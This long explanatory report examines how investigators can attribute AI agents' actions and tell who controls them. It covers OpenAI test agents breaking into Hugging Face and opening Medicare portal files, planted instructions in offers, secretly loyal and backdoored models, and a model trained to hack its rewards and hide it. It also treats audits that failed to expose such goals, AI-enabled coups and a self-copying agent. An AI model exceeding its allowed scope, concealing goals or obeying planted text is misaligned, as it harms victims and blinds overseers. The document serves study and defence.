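In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, investigated an attack for several days before it learned who was responsible. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of their hacking ability.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a model or an operator |
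| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI decides that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face had already learned a good deal by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that took many thousands of actions through a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company used AI to put more than 17,000 logged events in order, which took hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. Commercial AI services had blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

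According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the roughly 17,600 recovered actions came from logs on a code sandbox, a place to run programs, that the agent had used. So an investigator should look for records on services the agent passed through as well as on the victim's machines.

None of this identified OpenAI. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any. It had reported the attack to the police, but they could have demanded a host's records only if they had a reason to suspect that host.

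The breakthrough on 20 July came from comparing notes. OpenAI's technical report describes three matches:

- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.
- The network name of a server inside OpenAI appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- Both companies had come across the same account on the outside service.

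The credentials alone would have been inconclusive, because the agents had found many of the passwords on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name was better evidence, because an outsider would have had little reason to use it, except perhaps to frame OpenAI. All three matches together were very unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI could then check its own records to see which of its models had done what.

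Chocron and colleagues cite the case as an example of the missing link, since the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible company. They are right, although the server name was a less standard clue. It isn't clear when Hugging Face's staff noticed the name or understood it. If they had done so by 16 July, a phone call might have saved four days.

In this case, the answers to the five questions do not all point to the same party. OpenAI's staff set the agents a test to solve, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The credentials point to innocent people, including the owner of the account that the agents used for storage. An investigator working alone might have suspected that owner. The compute and the power to stop the agents point clearly to OpenAI, which halted the tests that day. OpenAI was therefore the operator, whether or not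 anyone there directed the attack.

OpenAI could quickly trace its agents inside its own network. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity there. Staff traced it to a test of the same kind and decided they did not need to stop it. But an operator that can identify its own agent within a day may still not connect that agent with a complaint from someone outside the company.

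Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose. OpenAI (2026) first blamed the incident on a combination of its models, including one it called "pre-release". A week later it said that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, sensibly argues that dated corrections like this are useful because they let readers see what each company knew and when. Investigators should therefore save every version of a company's statements.

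Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day in August as OpenAI's technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the matching of evidence a week later. The best outside support for the matching is Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI's admission is also strong evidence, since companies rarely confess to attacks they didn't carry out.

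### The Medicare portal

In another case, the operator took much longer to tell the victim. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

As with Hugging Face, OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the agent was its own. An outsider with only the portal's logs could probably have learned which files someone opened, when, and from what network address. An investigator can sometimes trace an address to a cloud company and then to its customer. But opening a file looks much the same whether a person or an agent does it, and a few opened files leave far fewer clues than thousands of hostile actions.

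The delay could also have destroyed evidence, because a website that kept its access logs for 60 days would have deleted the entries for 18 June by mid-August, before OpenAI's warning arrived. Any organisation that agents might visit has a reason to keep its logs for longer. An operator that discovers an incident should send the dates and addresses at once, even if its own investigation is unfinished.

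### Private operators

OpenAI was easy to question once someone suspected it, but a private individual may use several companies' models and have no reason to come forward. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. An investigator who asked only one of the two companies would have seen only part of the attack.

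Identifying the account behind an agent also may not identify the person who controls it. Chocron and colleagues cite another campaign, in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets. Anthropic, the host, published a report on the campaign, but the attackers are still identified only as a "suspected" Chinese state-sponsored group. A false name on the account, a prepaid card or a borrowed internet connection can end the search even after the host has identified the account.

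Suppose an account called Tansy posts 60 false reviews of a restaurant, and nobody knows who runs the account. The review site has the account's sign-up email address and login times. If Tansy also has a website, another company has a record of who paid for it. The restaurant owner's lawyer can ask a court to order both companies to hand over these records. If Tansy replies to comments, an authorised investigator could also plant a marker by commenting about a dish that doesn't exist.

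The times of the reviews may help show whether a person triggers each one or has left a program to run by itself. One simple measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

If four gaps between posts last 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0 hours, their standard deviation divided by their average is about 0.02, which suggests a timer. If the gaps last 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is still four hours but the ratio is about 1.4, which looks more like someone who posts in the evening and then sleeps.

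The measure is easy to misread because a person can schedule posts in advance, and an agent that responds to new comments will post as irregularly as the commenters do. Regular posting doesn't clear the operator of responsibility either. If Tansy has posted every four hours since March because its operator once told it to ruin the restaurant, the operator is responsible for the campaign even if he hasn't looked at it since.

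## Agents that serve someone other than their stated operator

An agent can have a known operator and still serve somebody else. Suppose everyone agrees that Marsh runs Larkfield's five agents, and their account and passwords are in order. For two months the agents rent chips to a tenant called Brightwater at 10 per cent below the market price, and Marsh says he never asked for that. He may be lying, in which case the money should lead back to him. If he isn't, there are at least four explanations:

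1. Brightwater hid a sentence in its offer that told any AI reading it to accept.
2. Someone who worked on the model trained it to favour Brightwater.
3. The AI developer has a stake in Brightwater and changed the model in its last update.
4. The agents learned to close deals quickly, and Brightwater replies fastest.

Larkfield's lease records would look the same in all four cases.

### Which of these is control

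An agent's model reads its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, so it can mistake a line in a document for an order. An outsider who plants such a line directs the agent for as long as it obeys. Using one hidden sentence to win one lease is more like forging a signature than controlling the agent. Brightwater would come closer to control if it could redirect the agents whenever it wanted, for example by editing a web page that they check every morning. Even then, Brightwater's power would last only until Marsh noticed and blocked the page.

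A loyalty trained into the model is harder to remove. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody intentionally gave a model, so that it advances a particular party's interests without operators, users or auditors being told. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish this from general political bias and from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger such as a particular phrase. A fully loyal model would need no trigger, because it would look on its own for chances to help that party.

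A party may benefit from a model's loyalty without controlling the model. If an engineer trained the model to favour Brightwater and then left, and Brightwater never knew, Brightwater would be in the same position as Marsh's daughter. Control is easier to argue if the model keeps checking what the favoured party wants. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Whatever the cause, Musk could in principle have changed some of Grok's answers by posting something new.

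The AI developer can usually replace a model that it hosts, add instructions to it or close the customer's account, and none of these powers depends on secrecy. The US foreign-investment test could count even an unused power of this kind as control, if the power extended to important enough decisions. To prove control in fact, an investigator would need evidence that the developer had used its power to steer the leases. A routine security update would not be enough.

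In the fourth case, Marsh has lost some control over the agent, but nobody else controls it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines "misalignment" as an AI having goals that differ from what its developers or deployers intended, and argues that the resulting risk can be functionally indistinguishable from the risk posed by a human insider. The records alone may therefore not show whether an agent has a bad goal or is secretly serving someone else.

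| Cause | Does another party have control? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Yes, while the outsider can keep sending them | The agent behaves normally once someone removes a particular document or page |
| Trained-in loyalty | Yes, if the favoured party arranged it or can steer it | Favouritism follows one name across unrelated tasks; the training record has gaps |
| Supplier's powers | Potentially, and in fact only when the supplier uses them | Conduct changes on the date of an update, though the operator's instructions did not |
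| Misdirected goals | No | Conduct follows speed, a score or some other target, whoever benefits |

It makes sense for Marsh to search Brightwater's offer for hidden text first, since that takes a few minutes, and then run the agent again on a clean copy. To check for a change by the supplier, he needs a log of the model version used for each deal. He could also run a fixed set of test tasks after every update.

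Only the developer can supply the training record, which should show what data went in, where it came from and who approved each change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs for this purpose. Developers often lose records for innocent reasons, so a gap proves little. But if the records for one weekend are missing, and the next version of the model is the first to favour Brightwater, the investigator should interview whoever was working that weekend.

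An agent can also help another party by disclosing information to it. If Brightwater's opening bid always equals Larkfield's secret minimum price, somebody or something has probably told Brightwater the minimum. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a test for this, in which the agent receives private facts and limits and then deals with a counterparty. *Loyal Agents* (2026) treats the disclosure as the harm, because nobody can take it back. But an agent that leaks information may just be careless, so the investigator should check whether it also tells other tenants.

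### The paired test

The most direct test for favouritism is to give the agent the same task twice and change only who benefits. An investigator could write 200 realistic contests, each between two bids for Larkfield's chips, one in Brightwater's name and the other in the name of a similar company, Eastmoor. After the agent picks a winner, the investigator swaps only the names and runs the contest again.

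Suppose the agent picks the same bid both times in 150 contests, so the names made no difference. In 35 it picks Brightwater both times, and in 15 it picks Eastmoor both times. Brightwater has then won 55 per cent of the 400 runs and Eastmoor 45 per cent. With *n* contests, of which *b* followed Brightwater's name and *c* followed Eastmoor's, the gap and its 95 per cent interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

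This gives 10 percentage points, plus or minus 6.8, so the agent's preference for Brightwater is probably between 3 and 17 points. If the investigator had run only 50 contests and got the same proportions, the interval would be about −4 to 24 points, so the agent might have no preference.

The investigator should choose a second company that is about as well known as the first. If Brightwater is famous and Eastmoor is not, the agent may just be picking the name it knows. The investigator should also vary which bid comes first, because a model may favour whichever it reads first. If the 200 contests are really ten contests with small changes to the wording, the interval will look narrower than it should.

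Another difficulty arises when there is no suspect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates for the principal behind a secret loyalty, including the heads of AI companies and senior officials of hostile states. Adding technical insiders raises the estimate to between 500 and 2,000. If an auditor tested an impartial agent for loyalty to each of 25 candidates at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72 per cent.

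One remedy is to require a result that chance would produce less than 0.2 per cent of the time, which is 5 per cent divided by 25. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur by chance a little under 1 per cent of the time. The Brightwater result is good evidence if Brightwater was the only suspect, but it fails the stricter standard if Brightwater was the worst of 25. In that case, the auditor should write 200 new contests and test Brightwater alone.

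### Favouritism in released models

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues ran paired tests on commercial models in *Value Leakage* (2026). In one test, a user with an interesting job is offered a better-paid but duller one and asks for research papers that might help. Only the names of the two companies change between versions. Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic, cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

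The paper is real and relevant, so a user who saw one answer could hardly have noticed anything wrong. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 per cent of its answers about offers from Anthropic, while most of the other models almost never mentioned one. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI in this test, and Google's were slightly biased against Google.

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Investigators examining an agent's wallet should therefore look at the payments it gave up on as well as those it made.

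An agent can favor a party in a paired test without that party having arranged it. When Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, many gave higher or lower figures depending on which would send a donation to a good cause, even though no charity controls those models.

Finke and Casper (2026) looked for the same kind of partiality on a larger scale in *Corporate Loyalty*. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Because some companies' scandals might be minor, they compared each company's models with other models on the same stories. They also compared each company's models with themselves on stories about other companies, in case those models were lenient about every company.

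On a scale where 0 means no partiality and 1 means total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The 95 per cent intervals for all four exclude zero. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. OpenAI's models were slightly partial about the news but not about job offers, so an agent that passes a paired test on one kind of task may still fail on another.

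These results do not establish why the models behave this way. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may have intended it or caused it by accident (for instance, by training on its own staff's writing), or that the model itself may have come to protect its maker's reputation without the company playing any part. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies. That could be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

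The favoured party can also be the agent's own boss. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports that eight leading models, working under a chief executive, gave business advice that favoured the executive's personal incentives at the company's expense, though nobody had told them to. If Marsh would earn a bonus from a Brightwater lease, the agents might favour Brightwater for that reason, and he could be telling the truth when he says he never asked them to.

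Removing the names may solve the problem even if nobody finds its cause. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, coding agents graded answers labeled with the models that had supposedly written them, and the labels affected the grades. The bias disappeared when the agents had to load only the questions and answers. Marsh could have his agents compare bids without seeing who made them.

### Audits of models with hidden goals

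Researchers who study detection usually build a model with a hidden goal and test whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are far too few to estimate a success rate.

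Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses after each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
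| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus transcript summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra tools sometimes made the auditor worse. The "honesty" tool led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on those false admissions. How the researchers had trained a model affected the auditor's success about as much as the tools did. Average success ranged from 51 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22 per cent on the hardest.

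One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it. When the auditor had two models with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor learned from this which beneficiary to test for, and then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of the other.

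Auditors without such a clue did much worse in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The test models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held certain views. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations, and in at most 1 per cent when another politician replaced the first. Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five standard techniques and never found the loyalty without the politician's name. With the name, the best technique worked 17 per cent of the time on one model and less often on the others.

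Auditors who knew both the name and the circumstances could run something close to the paired test. They saw loyal behaviour in 18 per cent of attempts for the right politician and in 4 to 8 per cent for four others. They needed the comparison because, in a separate audit, an untrained model also produced loyal-looking answers when pushed hard enough. An auditor who knew neither the name nor the circumstances would need 20,000 conversations to test 25 possible principals in 40 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination.

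Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They gave an AI monitor random samples of it, diluted to different degrees with ordinary conversations. Depending on the dilution, the researchers had planted between 33 and 71 per cent of the examples the monitor flagged as most concerning. Each percentage is based on only three to seven examples, and a more careful attacker might use data that looks innocent. Even so, an investigator who can get the training data should probably start there rather than by questioning the model.

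### From test models to real ones

A high success rate on test models may not carry over to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of it, while a goal that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. They also don't know which of their training methods produces models most like the ones auditors will face.

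*How to train your model organism* (2026) sets three conditions for a useful test model: it must reliably show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and avoid obvious signs of tampering in its writing and internal activity. The researchers had reported only the first for the model in the 2025 blind audit. Some of the auditors' success could therefore have come from side effects of the training that a real case would lack.

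Failures to detect a hidden loyalty probably carry over from test models to real cases better than successes do. If auditors cannot find a loyalty in a small model that two researchers built, they are unlikely to find one that a well-funded government put into a much larger model, at least by talking to it. A developer's own investigators can also read the training records, interview staff and use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tries probes on eight test models that deny their hidden goals, questioning each model about a goal it has and a goal it lacks.

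An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, but better evidence against crude favouritism, which paired tests can detect in ordinary use.

### Secret loyalties and coups

The most serious concern about secret loyalties is that they could help someone seize a government. Anyone attempting this normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Public scrutiny might stop an open loyalty, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret one is designed to escape that scrutiny.

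The main counterargument is that nobody has shown that a deployed system has a deliberate secret loyalty. Grok's searches for Musk's views are the closest public case, and xAI says they were unintended. Banerjee and Aarne, who take the threat seriously, think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone else's behalf. That judgement may soon be out of date. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face kept going for three days, though there is no sign that they did it for an outsider.

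The lack of known secret loyalties is only modestly reassuring, because the audits described above would probably have missed a carefully hidden one, but it is not evidence that they exist either. An investigator who finds an agent favouring someone today should consider a planted instruction or a supplier's settings much more likely than a secret loyalty.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects the risk to become serious within a few years, once AI systems can train their own successors and pass a loyalty on to them. It argues that a secret loyalty would be easier to defend against than an AI's own misdirected goals. There are few enough possible principals that testers can check for loyalty to each one by name, and a single principal is unlikely to have planted a loyalty in every leading developer's models, so models from different companies can check each other's work.

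Marsh could show Brightwater's offers to models from three developers. If only one picked Brightwater, he would have reason to suspect that model. If all three did, he should read the offers again, because they may be good, or the hidden sentence may work on every model that reads it.

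## When no person appears to be in control

Wren is a hypothetical AI agent that publishes a newsletter about the market for AI chips. It gathers the news, writes each issue, takes subscriptions in cryptocurrency and pays for its own server. It wrongly reports that Larkfield is bankrupt, and two tenants cancel their leases. Larkfield's lawyer wants a correction and damages, but the newsletter names no publisher, and the hosting company has only a false name and a wallet address for its customer.

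The lawyer hasn't found anyone who controls Wren, but someone still might. The blogger soniafpearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" if its actions can't usefully be traced to a legally accountable person or institution. An agent may be untethered because its creator has died, or because its creator is in North Korea, beyond the reach of most courts. The creator in North Korea could still be giving the agent orders.

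### Four situations and a test for each

| Situation | Test | Result that would confirm it for Wren |
|---|---|---|
| A human is hidden | Follow the money, and interrupt something the agent needs | Subscription income reaches a person, or someone complains when the server stops |
| A human could intervene but does not | Ask that person to make a harmless change | The founder changes the colour of the newsletter's title within minutes |
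| A human approves everything without deciding anything | Plant bad proposals among the real ones | The editor approves issues with obvious mistakes in them |
| No human can intervene | List everything the agent needs, and look for anyone who can change or withdraw it | The list is complete and nobody on it has that power |

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes owners who deliberately make an agent untraceable to avoid tax or liability for accidents. The agent seems to work for itself but secretly passes its earnings to the owner. Following Wren's money might therefore lead to an owner, but not if the owner profits in some other way, such as by renting chips to the tenants who left Larkfield. The hosting company could also suspend the server for an hour and see who complains. If no one did, that would prove little, because a careful owner would wait, and Wren may have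 a copy elsewhere.

If the lawyer finds the founder, the founder may say that he set Wren running two years ago and hasn't looked at it since. He still has control if his password works. Whether he is to blame for the false story depends more on what he knew. If the lawyer told him about the story on Monday and it was still online on Friday, he had four days to remove it.

Proving that no human can intervene is much harder than finding one who can, because the lawyer would have to rule out everybody. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that nobody can intervene, unless she can explain how Wren works and why each of the usual ways to stop it is unavailable.

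### Approving without deciding

Suppose Wren has an editor, Ines, who must approve every issue. She approved all 240 issues last year, usually within six seconds.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), by Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, offers a way to describe what Ines may have lost. It borrows the idea of a decisive coalition from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome together, and minimal if it would lose that power if any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

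Any two members of a three-person editorial board can carry a majority vote, so the board has three minimal coalitions. If an AI system replaces one person, two of these pairs include the AI, but every pair still includes a human. If AI systems replace two people, the two systems can decide everything between themselves, and the remaining human can decide nothing alone. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so identifying the humans' loss of control requires a list of each coalition's members.

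In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the board has gone through both human disenfranchisement, because fewer humans take part, and AI enfranchisement, because AI systems have joined the deciding group. Their remaining pathway, agenda control, fits Ines better. She has the only vote, but Wren reads 300 stories a day and shows her four. If three of them are dull, Wren has practically chosen the lead story. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says agenda control would be almost invisible, because people would never learn about the options the AI left out.

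He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Ines's record looks bad on the first two measures. But Wren's work may be good enough that she never needs to override it, just as a busy manager may approve everything a capable subordinate proposes.

An investigator can separate these explanations by planting an obvious falsehood in each of 20 draft issues. If Ines catches 18, she is reading the drafts. If she catches only two, she is not, although she still has the power to refuse them and may still be responsible for what she approves. Someone else should be ready to stop any issue she misses. To test for agenda control, the investigator could show her a random sample of the stories Wren discarded and ask whether she would have preferred any of them.

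Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Taken literally, this description also fits an ordinary company whose sole owner makes every decision. So the end state is alarming only if the coalition contains no humans, or includes a human like Ines who does not really decide.

### Why the law looks for a human being

Anti-money-laundering law requires a named beneficial owner even when no person appears to be in control. That owner has to be a natural person, partly because a chain of companies can always have one more company at the top. Officials also cannot question or imprison a company, and its owners can close it and open another within a week.

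A bank that finds no person in control records a senior managing official instead, even if that official controls nothing. Suppose a company ran Wren and had one human employee, a part-time bookkeeper with the title of managing director. The bank's file would contain a genuine name and passport, and would look as complete as any other unless the bank had noted why it recorded her.

The Tax Justice Network separates four ways in which AI might be involved in a company:

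1. A person uses AI to invent a fake identity for the register.
2. A person uses AI to set up companies automatically.
3. A person registers a company but lets only AI control it.
4. An AI system registers the company and controls it.

A human is still in control in the first two cases, which raise much the same problems as nominees and ready-made companies. In the fourth, somebody might ask an AI system to make money, and the system might decide that it needed a company. The person who made the request might own no part of that company. A registry could try to keep AI systems out with the kind of test websites use to detect bots, but the Tax Justice Network warns that AI may eventually be able to pass those tests.

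Ownership charts with no people on them are not new. In the Tax Justice Network's example, John sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B. He then transfers his shares in A to B, so each company owns the other. John no longer appears on the chart, but he is still the beneficial owner because he signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts.

Unpredictability is a doubtful test of whether an AI has taken control of a company from people. Shareholders cannot predict what a new chief executive will do, but they keep control because they can dismiss her. Similarly, if the founder of an AI-run company can switch the AI off or replace it, a human is still in control, even if the founder understands none of its decisions. The Tax Justice Network, however, thinks a company that AI truly controls would differ from one run by an ordinary program, because even the AI's developers could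 not always predict or explain its decisions. Its example of an ordinary program is one that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, whose author remains in control through the instructions.

The Tax Justice Network proposes counting anyone who benefits as a beneficial owner. This would identify a founder who lives on Wren's subscription income, but registers would need to collect details of companies' assets, bank accounts and payments as well as passport details. The registers would still show no owner if Wren spent all its income on servers.

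### A company with no members

An AI agent in the United States might be able to use a company that has no owner at all. A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of shareholders, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that it could be left with none. Fagan sets out the steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its member.
2. She enters into an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program specifies.
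3. She withdraws, and the company has no members.

If this works, the company can continue to hold property and make contracts as the program directs. Other kinds of business are less suitable. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, and partnerships have historically needed at least two partners.

The main objection is that an LLC without members may not last. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for US states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member.

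Fagan replies that the operating agreement may be able to remove this limit. The Act lists the grounds for dissolution that an agreement cannot change, including fraud and illegality, and having no members is not among them. New York's law is more explicit, and allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement. Even so, Fagan is unsure whether a company would survive beyond the grace period. A court might well decide that the period exists to give people time to find a new member, not to let them create companies that run forever without one.

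If Wren belonged to such a company, Larkfield's lawyer should find out who wrote the operating agreement, who can amend it and who maintains the program. A founder who resigned but kept the administrator password could still control the program. Fagan also notes that courts can sometimes hold a creator liable for a separate company's acts if the creator still has some connection with the company.

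### Keys that nobody can read

A developer can also use hardware to give up some of his control over an agent. Some processors have a secure enclave, a sealed area that can create a private key and sign payments with it. If the enclave works as designed, not even the machine's owner can read the key. A developer who put Wren's only key in an enclave could truthfully say that he was unable to spend its money himself.

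He might still control the program that spends it, and other people might be able to stop it.

| What to check | Who may have power |
|---|---|
| Updates to the program | The developer, if the enclave accepts any new version that he has signed |
| Origin of the key | Anyone who made the key elsewhere and kept a copy before putting it in |
| Instructions | The owner of any account whose messages the program obeys |
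| Language model | The company that hosts the model, which can change it or close Wren's account |
| Server bills | Whoever pays when the wallet is empty |
| Electricity | The owner of the machine or the building |

An enclave can often produce a signed report identifying the program inside it. This helps show whether anyone has changed the program, but somebody still has to read the code to learn what it does. Suppose Wren's unchanged program makes any payment that a particular social media account requests. The account's owner controls the money, even though he has never seen the key.

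Switching an agent off is also different from taking it over. Fagan points out that the owner of a private server can cut the power or remove the drives even if the AI on it is encrypted. But if the enclave held the only copy of Wren's key, destroying the enclave would mean no one could ever access the money again. Under the transfer test, the host can block every payment but cannot make one, and it cannot make Wren publish a correction either.

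### The Tornado Cash ruling

A program on a blockchain is harder to switch off than one on a single computer, because many computers run it. In 2024 a US appeals court had to decide whether the government could sanction such a program when nobody could alter it.

The program was part of Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. A user puts a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret password. The user can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. If enough people use the pool, an observer cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals.

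Each Tornado Cash pool is a smart contract, a program that carries out its instructions automatically. The developers could originally change the pools, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, citing its use by North Korean hackers to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six users sued and lost in the district court, but won their appeal on 26 November 2024.

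Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains the appeal court's reasoning:

1. The sanctions laws let the government block "property" in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest.
2. In its ordinary meaning, property is something that can have an owner.
3. Ownership requires at least some power over the thing, and one of its most important parts is the right to exclude other people.
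4. Nobody can change the pools, remove them or keep anyone from using them, so nobody can own them.

The Treasury argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services of any kind. Willett answered that the pools were neither, and that even contracts and services count as property only if someone can own rights in them. He added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from using the pools.

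The ruling covers only the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could change. Other parts could still be changed, including a register of middlemen who pay network fees for users. Holders of a Tornado Cash token who locked up their tokens could vote on some features and receive a share of the fees that the register collected, but they could not change the pools. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, because its finding about property settled the appeal.

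BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* predicts that the ruling may have limited reach, because many similar organisations keep some control of their services. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* says the ruling creates a clear distinction between truly unchangeable programs and those that use a proxy. A proxy has a permanent address but passes requests to a second program, which somebody may be able to replace. An investigator who examined only the proxy could wrongly conclude that nobody was in control.

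The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The ruling did not clear the people who built the service. Dutch authorities had arrested one developer on money-laundering charges, and US prosecutors had charged two others. A person may be responsible for creating or promoting a program they can no longer change, much as someone who releases a wild animal may be responsible for what it does.

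### Who should answer for a copied agent

Suppose Wren has copied itself. One copy runs on an accounting firm's own server, another in a rented cloud account, and a third on a student's home computer. All three write for the newsletter, and nobody knows which one wrote that Larkfield was bankrupt.

| Who or what would answer | Result for the three copies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The creator | One person or company answers for all of them | The creator may be unknown |
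| The owner of the host machine | Possibly a different party for each copy | Larkfield has to find out which copy wrote the story |
| The first party to take custody | Possibly a different owner for each copy | Catching one does not stop the others |
| A registered company for the agent | One company answers for every copy that acts in its name | A copy can act without using that name |
| A bond or insurance | A fund pays, up to its limit | Three copies can do more damage than the fund covers |

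Fagan would normally give a traceable agent to its creator under accession, the principle that the owner of a cow also owns her calf. In his main example, a company builds an AI tool that searches for gaps between patents. Without telling anyone, the tool creates a second AI business that exploits the gaps it has found. Fagan would give the business to the company, because companies will invest less in such tools if they cannot keep what the tools produce. He adds that the company could be strictly liable for the tool's acts, meaning liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

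This would suit Larkfield's lawyer, who would not need to know which copy wrote the story. It is harder to apply if other people have altered the copies. As soniafpearson notes, somebody may have retrained a model or merged it with another party's model, and then the agent has several creators.

When the creator is unknown, Fagan considers the host. If Wren is on a server that only the accounting firm can use, it probably came from inside the firm, and Fagan would make the firm its owner. This inference holds only if nobody outside the firm had access. If Wren broke into the server, the rule would still make the firm its owner, even though the firm was the victim.

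Fagan does not extend the rule to cloud companies because they did nothing to attract a particular agent and have no special reason to improve it. He would give ownership of an untraceable agent in the cloud to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody of it, as a hunter owns the elk he catches. If an agent is not worth catching, a government or charity could offer a bounty. He opposes automatic government ownership because officials without rivals would have little reason to hurry.

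He also thinks this rule would rarely discourage people from creating agents. Suppose an agent costs 91 to build and will be worth 100. A creator who expected a 10 per cent chance of losing it would value it at 90 and not build it. But people who lose things by accident usually didn't expect to, so they would have built the agent anyway.

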